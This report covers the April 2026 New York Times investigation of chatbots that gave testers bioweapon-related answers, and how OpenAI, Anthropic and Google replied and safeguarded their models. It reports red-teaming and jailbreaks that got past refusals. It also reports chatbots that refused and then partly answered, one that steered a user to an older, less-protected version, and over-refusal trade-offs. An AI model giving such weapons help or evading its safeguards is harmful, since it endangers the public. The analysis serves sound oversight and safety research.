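# How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered the April 2026 New York Times report on chatbots and biological weapons

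## What the Times reported

On 29 April 2026 The New York Times published *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, an investigation by the reporter Gabriel J.X. Dance. Biosecurity experts had given the newspaper transcripts of their conversations with AI chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Some of the answers dealt with buying genetic material, turning it into a weapon and releasing it in public. The companies replied that the chats lacked the detail needed to cause harm, and that their safeguards were improving.

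The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues) defines a biological weapon as a pathogen (a disease-causing virus, bacterium or fungus) or a toxin that someone deliberately releases to cause disease, death or incapacitation. Such attacks have been rare and mostly small. The Times reported a few dozen worldwide since 1970, including the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, and said most experts still think a major attack is unlikely.

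Dozens of experts told the Times that AI, along with other recent technology, had meaningfully raised the risk of a biological attack that could kill millions, by increasing the number of people who could attempt one. Laboratory protocols were already on the internet, companies already sold synthetic DNA to consumers, and private laboratories already took on pieces of other people's projects. A chatbot can help one person organise all of it. Most of the experts did not say that an attack was now probable.

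### The testers

An AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University who has advised the US government on biological threats, to test a chatbot before its release. One evening in the summer of 2025, the chatbot described how to alter a notorious pathogen so that known treatments would fail, and how to release it in a large public transit system. Relman told the Times that the chatbot was answering questions he had not thought to ask. The company added some protections after his tests, but he considered them insufficient.

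This work is usually called red-teaming, which means trying to make a model behave harmfully so that its maker can fix the problems found. As a harmless example, a school might ask a teacher to try to get an AI homework helper to write a whole essay before pupils use it.

Relman's story is the most alarming in the article, but he had a confidentiality agreement and would not name the chatbot, so outsiders cannot tell whether it came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or another company. The chatbot had not yet been released to the public, and testers at that stage sometimes work with protections switched off. In April 2026, for example, three scientists from SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the filter that screens biological content off throughout. Dance does not say which protections were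 running during Relman's test.

Most of the article's examples from named chatbots came from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. He sometimes posed as a crime writer or an ethicist, and often as a scientist much like himself. Esvelt has warned about synthetic biology for years, and he wants AI companies to withhold a wider range of biological information and share it only with approved users. None of that makes his transcripts less genuine, but he was looking for failures, as a red-teamer should, so the transcripts don't show how often chatbots fail.

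He had done something similar in 2023, when he asked ChatGPT for help assembling a pathogen that could cause mass death. ChatGPT gave him accurate instructions, including what to buy. He put the unassembled ingredients into test tubes, and a colleague took them to a White House meeting on biological risks. The colleague was Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, according to *how to solve ai biosecurity*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

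The third tester is a scientist in the American Midwest who feared professional reprisal and asked the newspaper not to name him. The article does not mention any work he has done for an AI company.

Dance writes that AI companies had enlisted a small group of experts to vet their products, and that some of them shared conversations. He specifies a company tie only for Relman and Esvelt, and he does not say that any company paid for the chats Esvelt shared. But the OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons*, an AI-generated summary in an incident database, describes the people who documented the chats as experts "hired by AI companies", which makes the whole collection sound like commissioned work.

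### The conversations

The Times received more than a dozen conversations and did not publish most of their text. Some retellings mistake the number of conversations for a number of people. StrategyPage's *NBC Weapons* (2026), for instance, attributes the transcripts to "more than a dozen experts", while Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* correctly reports more than a dozen exchanges. The error makes the evidence seem much broader, because a dozen experts would each have hit the same problem separately, whereas several of the chats came from one man. Dance does not say how many people contributed.

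These are the main examples in the article, including two that the newspaper obtained itself:

| Chatbot | Who obtained the answer | Subject of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, before release | Relman | Making a pathogen resist treatment and releasing it on public transit |
| ChatGPT | Esvelt | Spreading biological material over a US city from a weather balloon |
| Gemini | Esvelt | Ranking pathogens by the damage they could do to the cattle or pork industry |
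| Gemini | Esvelt | Getting a biological weapon through airport security |
| Claude | Esvelt | A recipe for a new toxin, adapted from a cancer drug |
| Google's Deep Research | The Midwestern scientist | Making a virus that once caused a pandemic |
| ChatGPT | The Times | Details of the virus from the 2023 White House demonstration |
| An older version of Claude | The Times | Conditions in which a microbe would devastate a major crop |

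Some of the examples are much more serious than others. The Midwestern scientist asked Deep Research, a Google tool that writes long reports, for a step-by-step protocol and received about 8,000 words. He found mistakes in the response but still thought it could significantly help someone with bad intentions. The livestock ranking only listed five threats to cattle and estimated the economic damage from each, without explaining how to produce any of them.

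In the weather-balloon chat, ChatGPT refused and then answered. A refusal is a reply in which a model, or the system around it, declines to give the substance of what the user asked. ChatGPT first gave repeated warnings and said it would not help model the dispersal of seeds, pollen or spores, but then it modelled pollen drifting over a large western city. SecureBio's testers saw the same pattern in the unreleased GPT-5.5, which sometimes explicitly refused and then completed part of the task anyway. The wording of a reply therefore doesn't reliably show whether the user got any of what they asked for.

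Companies can also err the other way by refusing harmless or legitimate requests, which is called over-refusal. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* has a good example of someone this would hurt: a graduate student who needs help with a PCR, a routine laboratory method for copying DNA, that keeps failing.

A refusal can come from the model or from a classifier, a separate automated filter that many chatbots use to check prompts or answers and that can block them. SecureBio counts the two kinds of refusal separately in its tests. A company can adjust a classifier without retraining the model, so a chatbot running the same model may answer a question in March and refuse it in April. The date of each chat is therefore important, but the article dates few of them.

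The newspaper's own ChatGPT example came from a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards. The Times used what it called a standard approach, one already known to work. The Claude example needed no jailbreak. Claude refused questions about the crop microbe but suggested continuing with an earlier version, which then gave the detail.

### How far the transcripts can be trusted

The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. The article clearly identifies two of them. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who once worked in one of the most secure laboratories in the United States, thought that logistical answers such as the balloon instructions could help skilled biologists refine a plan of attack.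 He said that experienced people often have less trouble making the virus than turning it into a weapon. Dance does not report a joint verdict or say how many of the seven found the chats dangerous.

Hanke and Kuhn judged whether the answers were plausible and useful. That is different from measuring uplift, which is how much a model increases someone's ability to do something compared with what they could do without it. To measure the uplift a chatbot gives home bakers, a researcher could ask one group to make a soufflé with the chatbot and another to make one with ordinary internet access, then compare the soufflés. The second group's results are the web baseline, meaning what people can do with the internet alone. Bengio and colleagues describe uplift studies with a similar design.

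A transcript is good evidence of what a chatbot will produce, but without a comparison group it can't show whether a few evenings of searching would have turned up the same material. Sceptics told the Times that searching would have, and that making a deadly virus takes years of hands-on practice in any case.

In one study the article cites, ChatGPT outscored 94% of expert virologists on hard questions about laboratory protocols. The model was OpenAI's o3, according to BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. SecureBio tested a version of a newer model, GPT-5.5, in April 2026, and it outscored every expert who had taken the group's virology test. These are scores on questions, though, and a person still has to do the laboratory work. Other research the article cites, including a study backed by AI companies, found that chatbots can help novices learn certain laboratory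 skills but are not particularly helpful with the full range of tasks needed to make a virus from scratch.

Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared viruses to Swiss watches and doubted that an amateur could take one apart and put it back together. But he worried about experienced people using AI, a view close to Kuhn's. On this point, the alarmed and the sceptical disagree less than the headline suggests. Chatbots may be most useful to people who already have some training.

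The article describes one case that did not come from testing. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician whom they accused of plotting an attack for the Islamic State group and of trying to extract a lethal toxin. A lead investigator told the Times that the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. The article places the arrest in August, but *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) dates the discovery of the plot to November 2025. It also reports that, according to investigators, the man had not managed to isolate the toxin. The case is evidence that a suspected attacker turned to chatbots, but it is weak evidence of uplift, since nobody knows how far he would have got with a search engine.

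Much of the material is also hard to judge because it is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves both beneficial research and weapons-making. SecureBio points out that methods for making vaccines can also be used to engineer harmful viruses. A government vet planning for an outbreak might want much the same livestock ranking that Gemini gave Esvelt. Brian Hie, a computational biologist at Stanford, told the Times that the latest version of Evo, an AI model he works with, can design proteins to fight cancer and could also design toxins that no one has seen before.

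Outsiders cannot settle these questions by reading the chats, because they have very little of the text and must rely on the experts' and the companies' accounts of it. Relman, worried that someone might copy the plan, asked the newspaper not to print which pathogen it involved or certain other details. Esvelt considered some of his conversations too dangerous to share at all. He and other scientists worried that news coverage could itself guide an attacker, which is a sensible reason for leaving the details out, but they hoped that public scrutiny would push the companies to make their products safer.

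The Times is suing OpenAI, alleging that the company violated copyright in developing its models. OpenAI denies the claims. The article discloses the lawsuit in the same passage as the companies' response.

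## The safeguards each company had by April 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had written policies on dangerous capabilities well before the Times article, and the policies work in broadly the same way. Each company sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. It tests new models against the threshold, and if a model reaches it, or the company can't tell whether it has, the company adds the safeguards before release.

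The companies set the thresholds themselves and made the final decision on whether a model had reached one. By April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were treating their strongest models as though they might have crossed the biological threshold, while Google had judged that Gemini had not.

### OpenAI

On 18 June 2025 OpenAI announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach the level it calls "High" in biology. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) defines a High model as one that could meaningfully assist novices with basic relevant training, enabling them to create biological or chemical threats. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, expected some successors of its o3 model to reach that level. OpenAI rated o3 itself below High despite its strong virology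 score.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, assesses the safeguards and advises management, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI said this could mean delaying a release, limiting who can use a model or turning off certain features. Dataconomy quotes Heidecke as saying that 99% performance would not be sufficient and that the company needed something like "near perfection".

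In July 2025 OpenAI gave the High rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer for its user. In the *ChatGPT agent* system card (the safety document a company publishes with a new model), OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was taking a precautionary approach. The rating meant that OpenAI had stopped relying on the model being too weak to help someone cause such harm.

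OpenAI still took that position when it released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, six days before the Times article. The test results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) were mixed:

- On 350 unpublished questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, GPT-5.5 beat the median expert score of 22.1%.
- On 108 questions about errors planted in published laboratory protocols, it fell short of the experts' consensus score of 54%.
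- On questions about practical know-how that people usually pick up at the bench, it fell short of the experts' 80%. GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computing power behind each answer, scored 81.67%.

OpenAI cautioned that such results are a lower bound, because better prompting or further training could bring out abilities that its testers missed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested GPT-5.5, including a version that refused less often. The center did not find a broad increase in biological capabilities relevant to national security, compared with a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful.

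The High rating did not cover every model in ChatGPT. On 5 May 2026, six days after the Times article, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) described that model as the first in the Instant series to receive High treatment in biology. The Instant models available on 29 April had therefore not received it. They may have had some of the same protections, since OpenAI had put early versions of its safeguards on several models below High, including o3.

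#### How OpenAI's layers fit together

At the innermost layer, OpenAI trains its models to refuse any request that is explicitly harmful or would enable someone to make a biological weapon. On dual-use subjects such as virology and genetic engineering, the models may give high-level explanations that help experts, but should withhold the detail a novice would need, including step-by-step instructions and help with failed experiments. OpenAI said it would err on the side of caution with the general public, which means accepting that its models will refuse some legitimate requests. It was also working on giving vetted institutions access to more helpful models, which is close to what Esvelt wants.

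Outside the model itself, OpenAI runs classifiers continuously to monitor every product that uses a frontier model. If a classifier flags a response as unsafe, it blocks the response and triggers an automated review, and people look at the case when needed. OpenAI can then suspend the account, investigate the user further and, in egregious cases, notify the police.

Each of these layers is meant to catch what the others miss. If someone finds wording that gets the model to answer a dangerous question, the filter can still block the answer, and the attempt may draw a reviewer's attention to the account. If the filter also fails, the person gets that answer but may lose the account before getting another.

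Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested this arrangement by hiring people to attack the safeguards. For the most sophisticated attacks, it paired biologists with jailbreak specialists, because few people are good at both. OpenAI reported that sustained attacks by experts got past the model's own training. The classifier then identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks, and the final launch version blocked all the serious ones the testers found and verified.

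This is good evidence that the filter was necessary, since the model failed without it. It is weaker evidence about attacks nobody had tried. The campaigns also focused on high-severity requests, so their results don't show how the system would handle something like the livestock ranking.

OpenAI opened a biology bug bounty, which rewarded outsiders for finding flaws the company had missed. Researchers could apply or be invited. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on a whole series of dangerous biology questions, whereas an ordinary jailbreak might work on only one. OpenAI wanted to know whether anyone could do this reliably after launch, so that it could fix the weakness quickly.

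In June 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon, and that it could not definitively predict what people would do. SecureBio had not systematically tested GPT-5.5 against jailbreaks, so it was unsure whether the safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user. It also thought the model's potential to help experts plan was still a critical concern. OpenAI's threshold for a High rating is about help to novices, so a model could help experts plan without meeting it.

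### Anthropic

Anthropic took the equivalent step two months before OpenAI, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Its Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into levels that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the threshold for ASL-3 as the ability to significantly help people with basic science or engineering backgrounds obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

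Like ChatGPT agent, Opus 4 had not been shown to be over the threshold, but Anthropic could no longer comfortably rule that out. It felt able to rule it out for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, partly because of an uplift trial. Other tests also showed a gap between Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's stronger models. In one long virology task with a threshold of 0.8, the later Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.912 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.635, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

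#### The classifiers and what surrounds them

Anthropic trains all Claude models to refuse harmful requests. ASL-3 adds Constitutional Classifiers, which are language models that screen both prompts and answers in real time for material that would help with the weapons Anthropic is worried about. In plans from October 2024, Anthropic described a classifier that updates its score while the answer is still appearing, so it can interrupt an answer that starts out harmless and turns dangerous halfway through.

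Anthropic designed the rest of the system on the assumption that an attacker without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, because making a biological weapon is a long and complicated process. Such an attacker would need a universal jailbreak that keeps working and doesn't make Claude's answers much worse. The defence can therefore miss some attempts and still stop the attacker, provided that universal jailbreaks are hard to find and don't last long.

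In May 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, and it paid outside firms to search public forums and black markets for them. More powerful classifiers would review conversations afterwards, when they could take longer because no user was waiting. Anthropic expected that it could often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days of finding a jailbreak, though a more fundamental weakness might take weeks or months to fix.

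Anthropic's best early evidence came from a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got past them on all eight. Those four spent about 50 hours on average, and each spent at least an estimated 33. Most of the jailbreaks also produced less detailed answers than an unprotected model would have given. However, the challenge used earlier and larger classifiers than the ones Anthropic put into its products, and Anthropic warned that the released system might be less robust.

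Anthropic then tested the release version on biology. Its staff applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful questions, producing about 10,000 test cases, and the system blocked 99.7% of them. In a separate experiment, they trained classifiers on variations of attacks that red-teamers had already made, then tested them on later attacks from the same data. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. On some harmless material, including a set of graduate-level biology questions, the rate of false alarms rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought more examples of harmless biology would probably correct this, but the experiment shows why a company can't simply make its filters as strict as possible.

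Even with all these layers, Anthropic expected that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak might be available on as many as one day in every five to ten. It expected such jailbreaks to weaken Claude's answers, but this rate is still well short of Heidecke's "near perfection". Anthropic said explicitly that its policy did not require safeguards to be 100% effective. The policy required "significant obstacles" on the most likely routes to harm.

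#### What had changed by 2026

The record looked better than that forecast in one respect nine months later, in February 2026, when Anthropic reported that it had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since launching the new classifiers. It had repeatedly changed them to make them more robust and cheaper to run, and generally held a dedicated bug bounty before introducing a significant change. The top reward had risen to $45,000, and an average of more than 100 people a month were taking part. Anthropic also ran identical prompts through its own service and the Amazon and Google cloud platforms to check that the classifiers blocked the same material on all three.

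Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix jailbreaks that bounty hunters and outside testers had found privately, and it was still working on the most recent one. It had also given less priority to checking conversations after the fact, because it found the results hard to act on. This probably made Anthropic more dependent on people reporting jailbreaks, which an attacker with a good one has little reason to do.

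Anthropic also let some customers use Claude without the classifiers, which might block legitimate questions from a vaccine researcher, for example. It vetted these customers by hand. One large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them. People with security clearances could use a separate product for the US government without classifiers. In May 2025 Anthropic had called it unlikely that an attacker would exploit an exemption. By February 2026 it called this unlikely "though not implausible", and it expected to grant more exemptions over time.

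The most important limit for an ordinary user was that several Claude models had no ASL-3 protection at all. Anthropic listed its models this way in February 2026:

| Protection | Claude models |
|---|---|
| ASL-3 | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 |
| ASL-2 | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Opus 3, Haiku 3.5 and older, less capable models |

The ASL-2 measures include a usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests and ways to report problems, but not the real-time classifiers. Anthropic considered this reasonable because it believed these models could give an attacker little help even with no protection. When the safeguards on a newer model stop a chat, a company may offer the user an older one, called a fallback model. A user who accepts may move from a model with classifiers to one without them. The Times got its details about the crop microbe after Claude suggested continuing with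 an earlier version.

Anthropic designed its classifiers to give priority to biological threats with pandemic potential, which would not include a crop disease or a toxin, though it described the range of subjects it refused as quite broad. It had not yet extended the classifiers to everything that might help a well-resourced team design a new kind of weapon. Doing so could obstruct useful biology, and the company wasn't sure the benefit to society would justify that.

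Anthropic acknowledged that its risk assessment was very uncertain. It rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon as "very low but not negligible", and it did not know whether its ASL-3 models had crossed the threshold. Its tests used stand-ins for the dangerous work, experts disagreed about how much hands-on skill matters, and nobody knew how capable a real attacker would be. Anthropic was also less confident in its safeguards against an attacker who needed only a short conversation, perhaps to get a plan they could carry out alone. This exception is important because a single transcript can show only what someone obtained in one conversation.

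#### The policy in force

Anthropic had also rewritten the policy behind these protections. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says the original version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The version of 24 February 2026 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

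Anthropic's practical commitment on biology remained fairly strong. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 2 April, commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, with classifiers at least as robust as the originals. Anthropic recommends that AI companies make a strong argument that their models won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expected to keep meeting this standard itself, but would not guarantee doing so against attackers who keep adapting.

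Version 3.2 took effect on 29 April, the day the Times published its article, apparently by coincidence. The changes Anthropic lists concern outside reviews of its risk reports and briefings for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, and none alters the biological safeguards.

### Google

Google's threshold may be harder to reach than the other companies', but it is difficult to compare with theirs. Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April, twelve days before the Times article. The framework calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The one that covers biology is CBRN Uplift Level 1, which a model reaches if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and thereby adds to expected harm "at severe scale".

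The reference scenarios are attacks that Google's experts have worked through in advance. "Expected harm" combines how bad an attack would be with how likely it is, and Google compares it with the expected harm in a world without generative AI. OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds mainly by how much a model could help someone with limited training, while Google also has to estimate the resulting damage. A model could give a beginner real help and still fall below Uplift Level 1 if the experts did not think it would add enough harm. Google DeepMind acknowledges that such estimates are highly uncertain because there is little historical data.

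Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, to give warning before a model reaches it. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that its models won't reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

#### Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro

An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the CBRN alert threshold. Google at first could not rule out that the model had reached Uplift Level 1, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* stated that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the alert threshold.

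Gemini 3 Pro's result is not evidence that Gemini had become less capable of helping, because Google had changed its method. In September 2025 it revised the framework, and its assessments began to focus more directly on real-world harm and less on capability alone. Google called the new version "more appropriately calibrated", and it may well be. On the published tests, Gemini 3 Pro was at least as good at biology as Deep Think. It did notably better on a set of questions about cloning DNA, and its score on SecureBio's virology test was not significantly different.

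Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro gave "accurate and occasionally actionable" information, but that its instructions were generally not new, complete or detailed enough to make low- or medium-resourced attackers significantly more capable. Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) said the next version could provide "highly accurate and actionable" information. Google tested this version in Deep Think mode, which gives the model more time to reason, and found that its instructions still fell short for "critical stages" of the process. Google again placed the model below both Uplift Level 1 and the alert threshold.

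The verdict was the same, but the margin seems to have narrowed. The later summary table dropped the word "occasionally" and described the shortcomings as concerning critical stages in particular. A change of a few words is weak evidence, especially as the later result came from Deep Think mode. Google gave little other information, as the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro has a short entry on CBRN and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail.

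That earlier report does explain how Google reached its judgement on Gemini 3 Pro. Experts divided each scenario into stages, set a web baseline for each and tried to get something better from the model. In biology, the model mostly saved time by gathering and summarising public information quickly. Outside testers found that it might save time for people with technical training but offered little to those with less, and sometimes made things worse for them. This fits Kuhn and Palacios's worry about experienced users. Google also considered early results from an uplift trial of an older Gemini model.

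#### Google's safeguards

Google's policy did not require the stronger safeguards because Gemini had not reached the threshold, but Google added some as a precaution. Google DeepMind lists filters on users' queries, other processing of inputs, and further training to follow safety rules. It says that internal and external teams continually try to break these safeguards.

Google treats a response as a violation if it gives concrete help with an attack, and as acceptable if it is abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. It also lets the model help with education, research and defence. This approach should cause fewer problems for students than a blanket refusal, but it leaves a lot to judgement, because an answer made up entirely of public facts can still save an attacker weeks of reading.

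Google published much less than Anthropic about how well these measures worked. The Gemini 3 Pro report says that the query filters and other guardrails "may include" the items on its list, and doesn't give their success rates against biological jailbreaks. The April 2026 framework lists more possible measures, including account moderation, user verification and bug bounties, but doesn't commit Google to any particular one.

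Google sets out a process for models that reach a threshold. Staff develop safeguards, test them and assess the remaining risk. An internal body must find that risk acceptable before Google releases the model, and Google may revise the assessment as it learns how people use the model. For a model at a critical level, staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument that they have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level.

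That decision depends partly on what other companies have already released. If another company's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. This reasoning makes sense for a single release, but if every company followed it, they could all use the weakest safeguards in the industry to justify their own releases.

Version 3.1 also added a lower CBRN threshold, called "tracked", for models that create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". Google says its response at this level will be proportionate to the lower risk. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card came out two months earlier, so it does not rate the model against the new level.

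*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's team, welcomes the tracked level because it should lead Google to act earlier. But the commentary points out that the framework never explains how significant harm differs from severe harm, the only real distinction between the two CBRN levels. It also criticises the lack of firm commitments to involve outside experts. Google accepts that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

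### The three positions on 29 April 2026

The table gives each company's published position on the day the Times article appeared. The entries for Anthropic's models come from the company's February risk report, and the entry for Gemini comes from its February model card.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Preparedness Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2, effective that day | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 |
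| Biological threshold | "High": meaningful help for novices with basic relevant training | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to make or use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Uplift Level 1: help for low- to medium-resourced actors that adds expected harm at a severe scale |
| Company's judgement | Treated GPT-5.5 as High, but not the Instant models then available | Could not rule out that its ASL-3 models had reached it; judged its ASL-2 models much less risky | Gemini 3.1 Pro below the threshold and the alert level |
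| Main protections | Refusal training, monitors that block answers, human review, account suspension | Refusal training on all models; real-time classifiers on ASL-3 models only | Refusal training and query filters, as a precaution |
| Bug bounty | Open to selected researchers, for universal biology jailbreaks | Up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak | One of several measures the policy allows for |
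| Admitted uncertainty | Assessments rest on assumptions that are hard to test | Less confidence where an attacker needs only brief help; no guarantee against attackers who adapt | Estimates of harm are highly uncertain and partly subjective |

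## Why the companies said the chats could not lead to harm

The only known replies from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are a few sentences in the New York Times article itself, mostly paraphrased by Dance. They came from unnamed spokespeople at OpenAI and Google and from Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic. No separate post or statement from any of the companies in the following days has been found, though one may exist.

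They don't all make the same claim:

| Who replied | About what | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| All three companies | The chats shared with the Times | The chats did not give enough detail to allow someone to cause harm |
| Google | Esvelt's Gemini chats | Google's biology experts had found the information publicly available and not harmful |
| Anthropic | Claude's toxin recipe | There is "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need to act |
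| OpenAI | The weather-balloon chat | It did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm" |
| OpenAI | The Gujarat arrest | Going by public reports, the physician had looked for information already online |
| Google | The Gujarat arrest | The company did not have enough information to comment |

Ynetnews mostly reported these replies separately, but other outlets combined them. The San Francisco news site SFist wrote that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all described the outputs as publicly available information, but only Google said that about the transcripts. OpenAI made a similar point about the Gujarat case, and Anthropic did not make it.

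Alexe applied OpenAI's remark about the balloon chat to the examples in general, and made it a claim about what an "untrained" person could do. OpenAI's spokesperson had said "someone", which includes an experienced biologist, so the original claim is stronger than Alexe's version and harder to defend.

### The argument behind the replies

In most of their replies, the companies argued that the chats gave users little uplift, meaning extra ability to cause harm. By this argument, a chatbot makes little difference if it repeats what a search would have found, however alarming the text looks, and the attempt fails anyway if the chatbot leaves out steps the user can't work out.

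Comparing models with the internet is a sensible way to think about the problem, and Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argued for it before the Times report. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) But the companies applied this reasoning unevenly in their replies to the Times.

The joint reply sets a very high threshold for harm, because a chat can lack enough detail for an attack and still bring someone closer to one. OpenAI's own policy sets the threshold at meaningful help and Anthropic's at significant help, and neither requires that a single chat be sufficient. Anthropic designed its safeguards on the assumption that an attacker without expertise would need dozens of answers. If so, almost any single transcript would lack enough detail, including transcripts of chats that Anthropic would very much want to stop.

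The joint reply also covered only the chats the Times had. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, The Wall Street Journal later reported that some ChatGPT users got step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought high school biology students could follow. Those were different conversations, so the joint reply may still be true.

Google's claim probably refers only to the livestock ranking and the airport chat, since Dance reports it straight after describing those two. Google listed the Deep Research virus protocol among the "more serious" requests that its newest models would no longer answer, and does not seem to have called the protocol harmless.

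An answer made up entirely of public information can still help someone, because it saves them the work of finding and combining the pieces. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, saw a "stark qualitative difference" between typing a question to get a combined answer and searching for the pieces yourself, probably without success.

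Seven months before the Times article, Anthropic had made a similar case against using what people can find on the web as the baseline. It pointed out that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that a website can't help when something goes wrong halfway through an unfamiliar procedure. A capable model might pick out the reliable material and answer questions as the work goes on. This is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot's answer is harmless just because the information in it is public.

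Esvelt said the recipe was for a toxin that would sterilise rodents, and that a biologist could adapt it to people relatively easily. Sanderford disagreed. She did not argue that the information was already public, which would have been difficult because Claude had apparently just invented the toxin. Her distinction between text and action covers two possibilities, that the recipe is wrong and that an attacker could not carry it out. She also acknowledged that AI posed risks, and said Anthropic accepted some unnecessary refusals "out of an abundance of caution".

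She may have had a different kind of person in mind than Esvelt, who was talking about a biologist. Whether someone can act on the text depends a great deal on who is reading it, and most of the evidence for the companies' view comes from people with hardly any laboratory experience.

### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of this kind, a randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial is almost certainly the study "backed by AI companies" that the Times mentioned.

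The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus any model they liked from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before learning which group they were in.

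The participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together represented making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the researchers chose harmless materials and kept the tasks separate. The participants had a goal, a stocked laboratory and an inventory that included things they didn't need, but no protocol. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

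The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Rate the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed it, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

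In the trial, AI made no detectable difference on the main measure. This supports Palacios's view that making a virus takes more skill than an amateur has. 144 of the 153 participants did not complete the core tasks, even with eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory. An attacker would also have to find a laboratory and buy the materials, which the trial did not test.

Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. In the DNA task, the models often gave people wrong sequences and reagents. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

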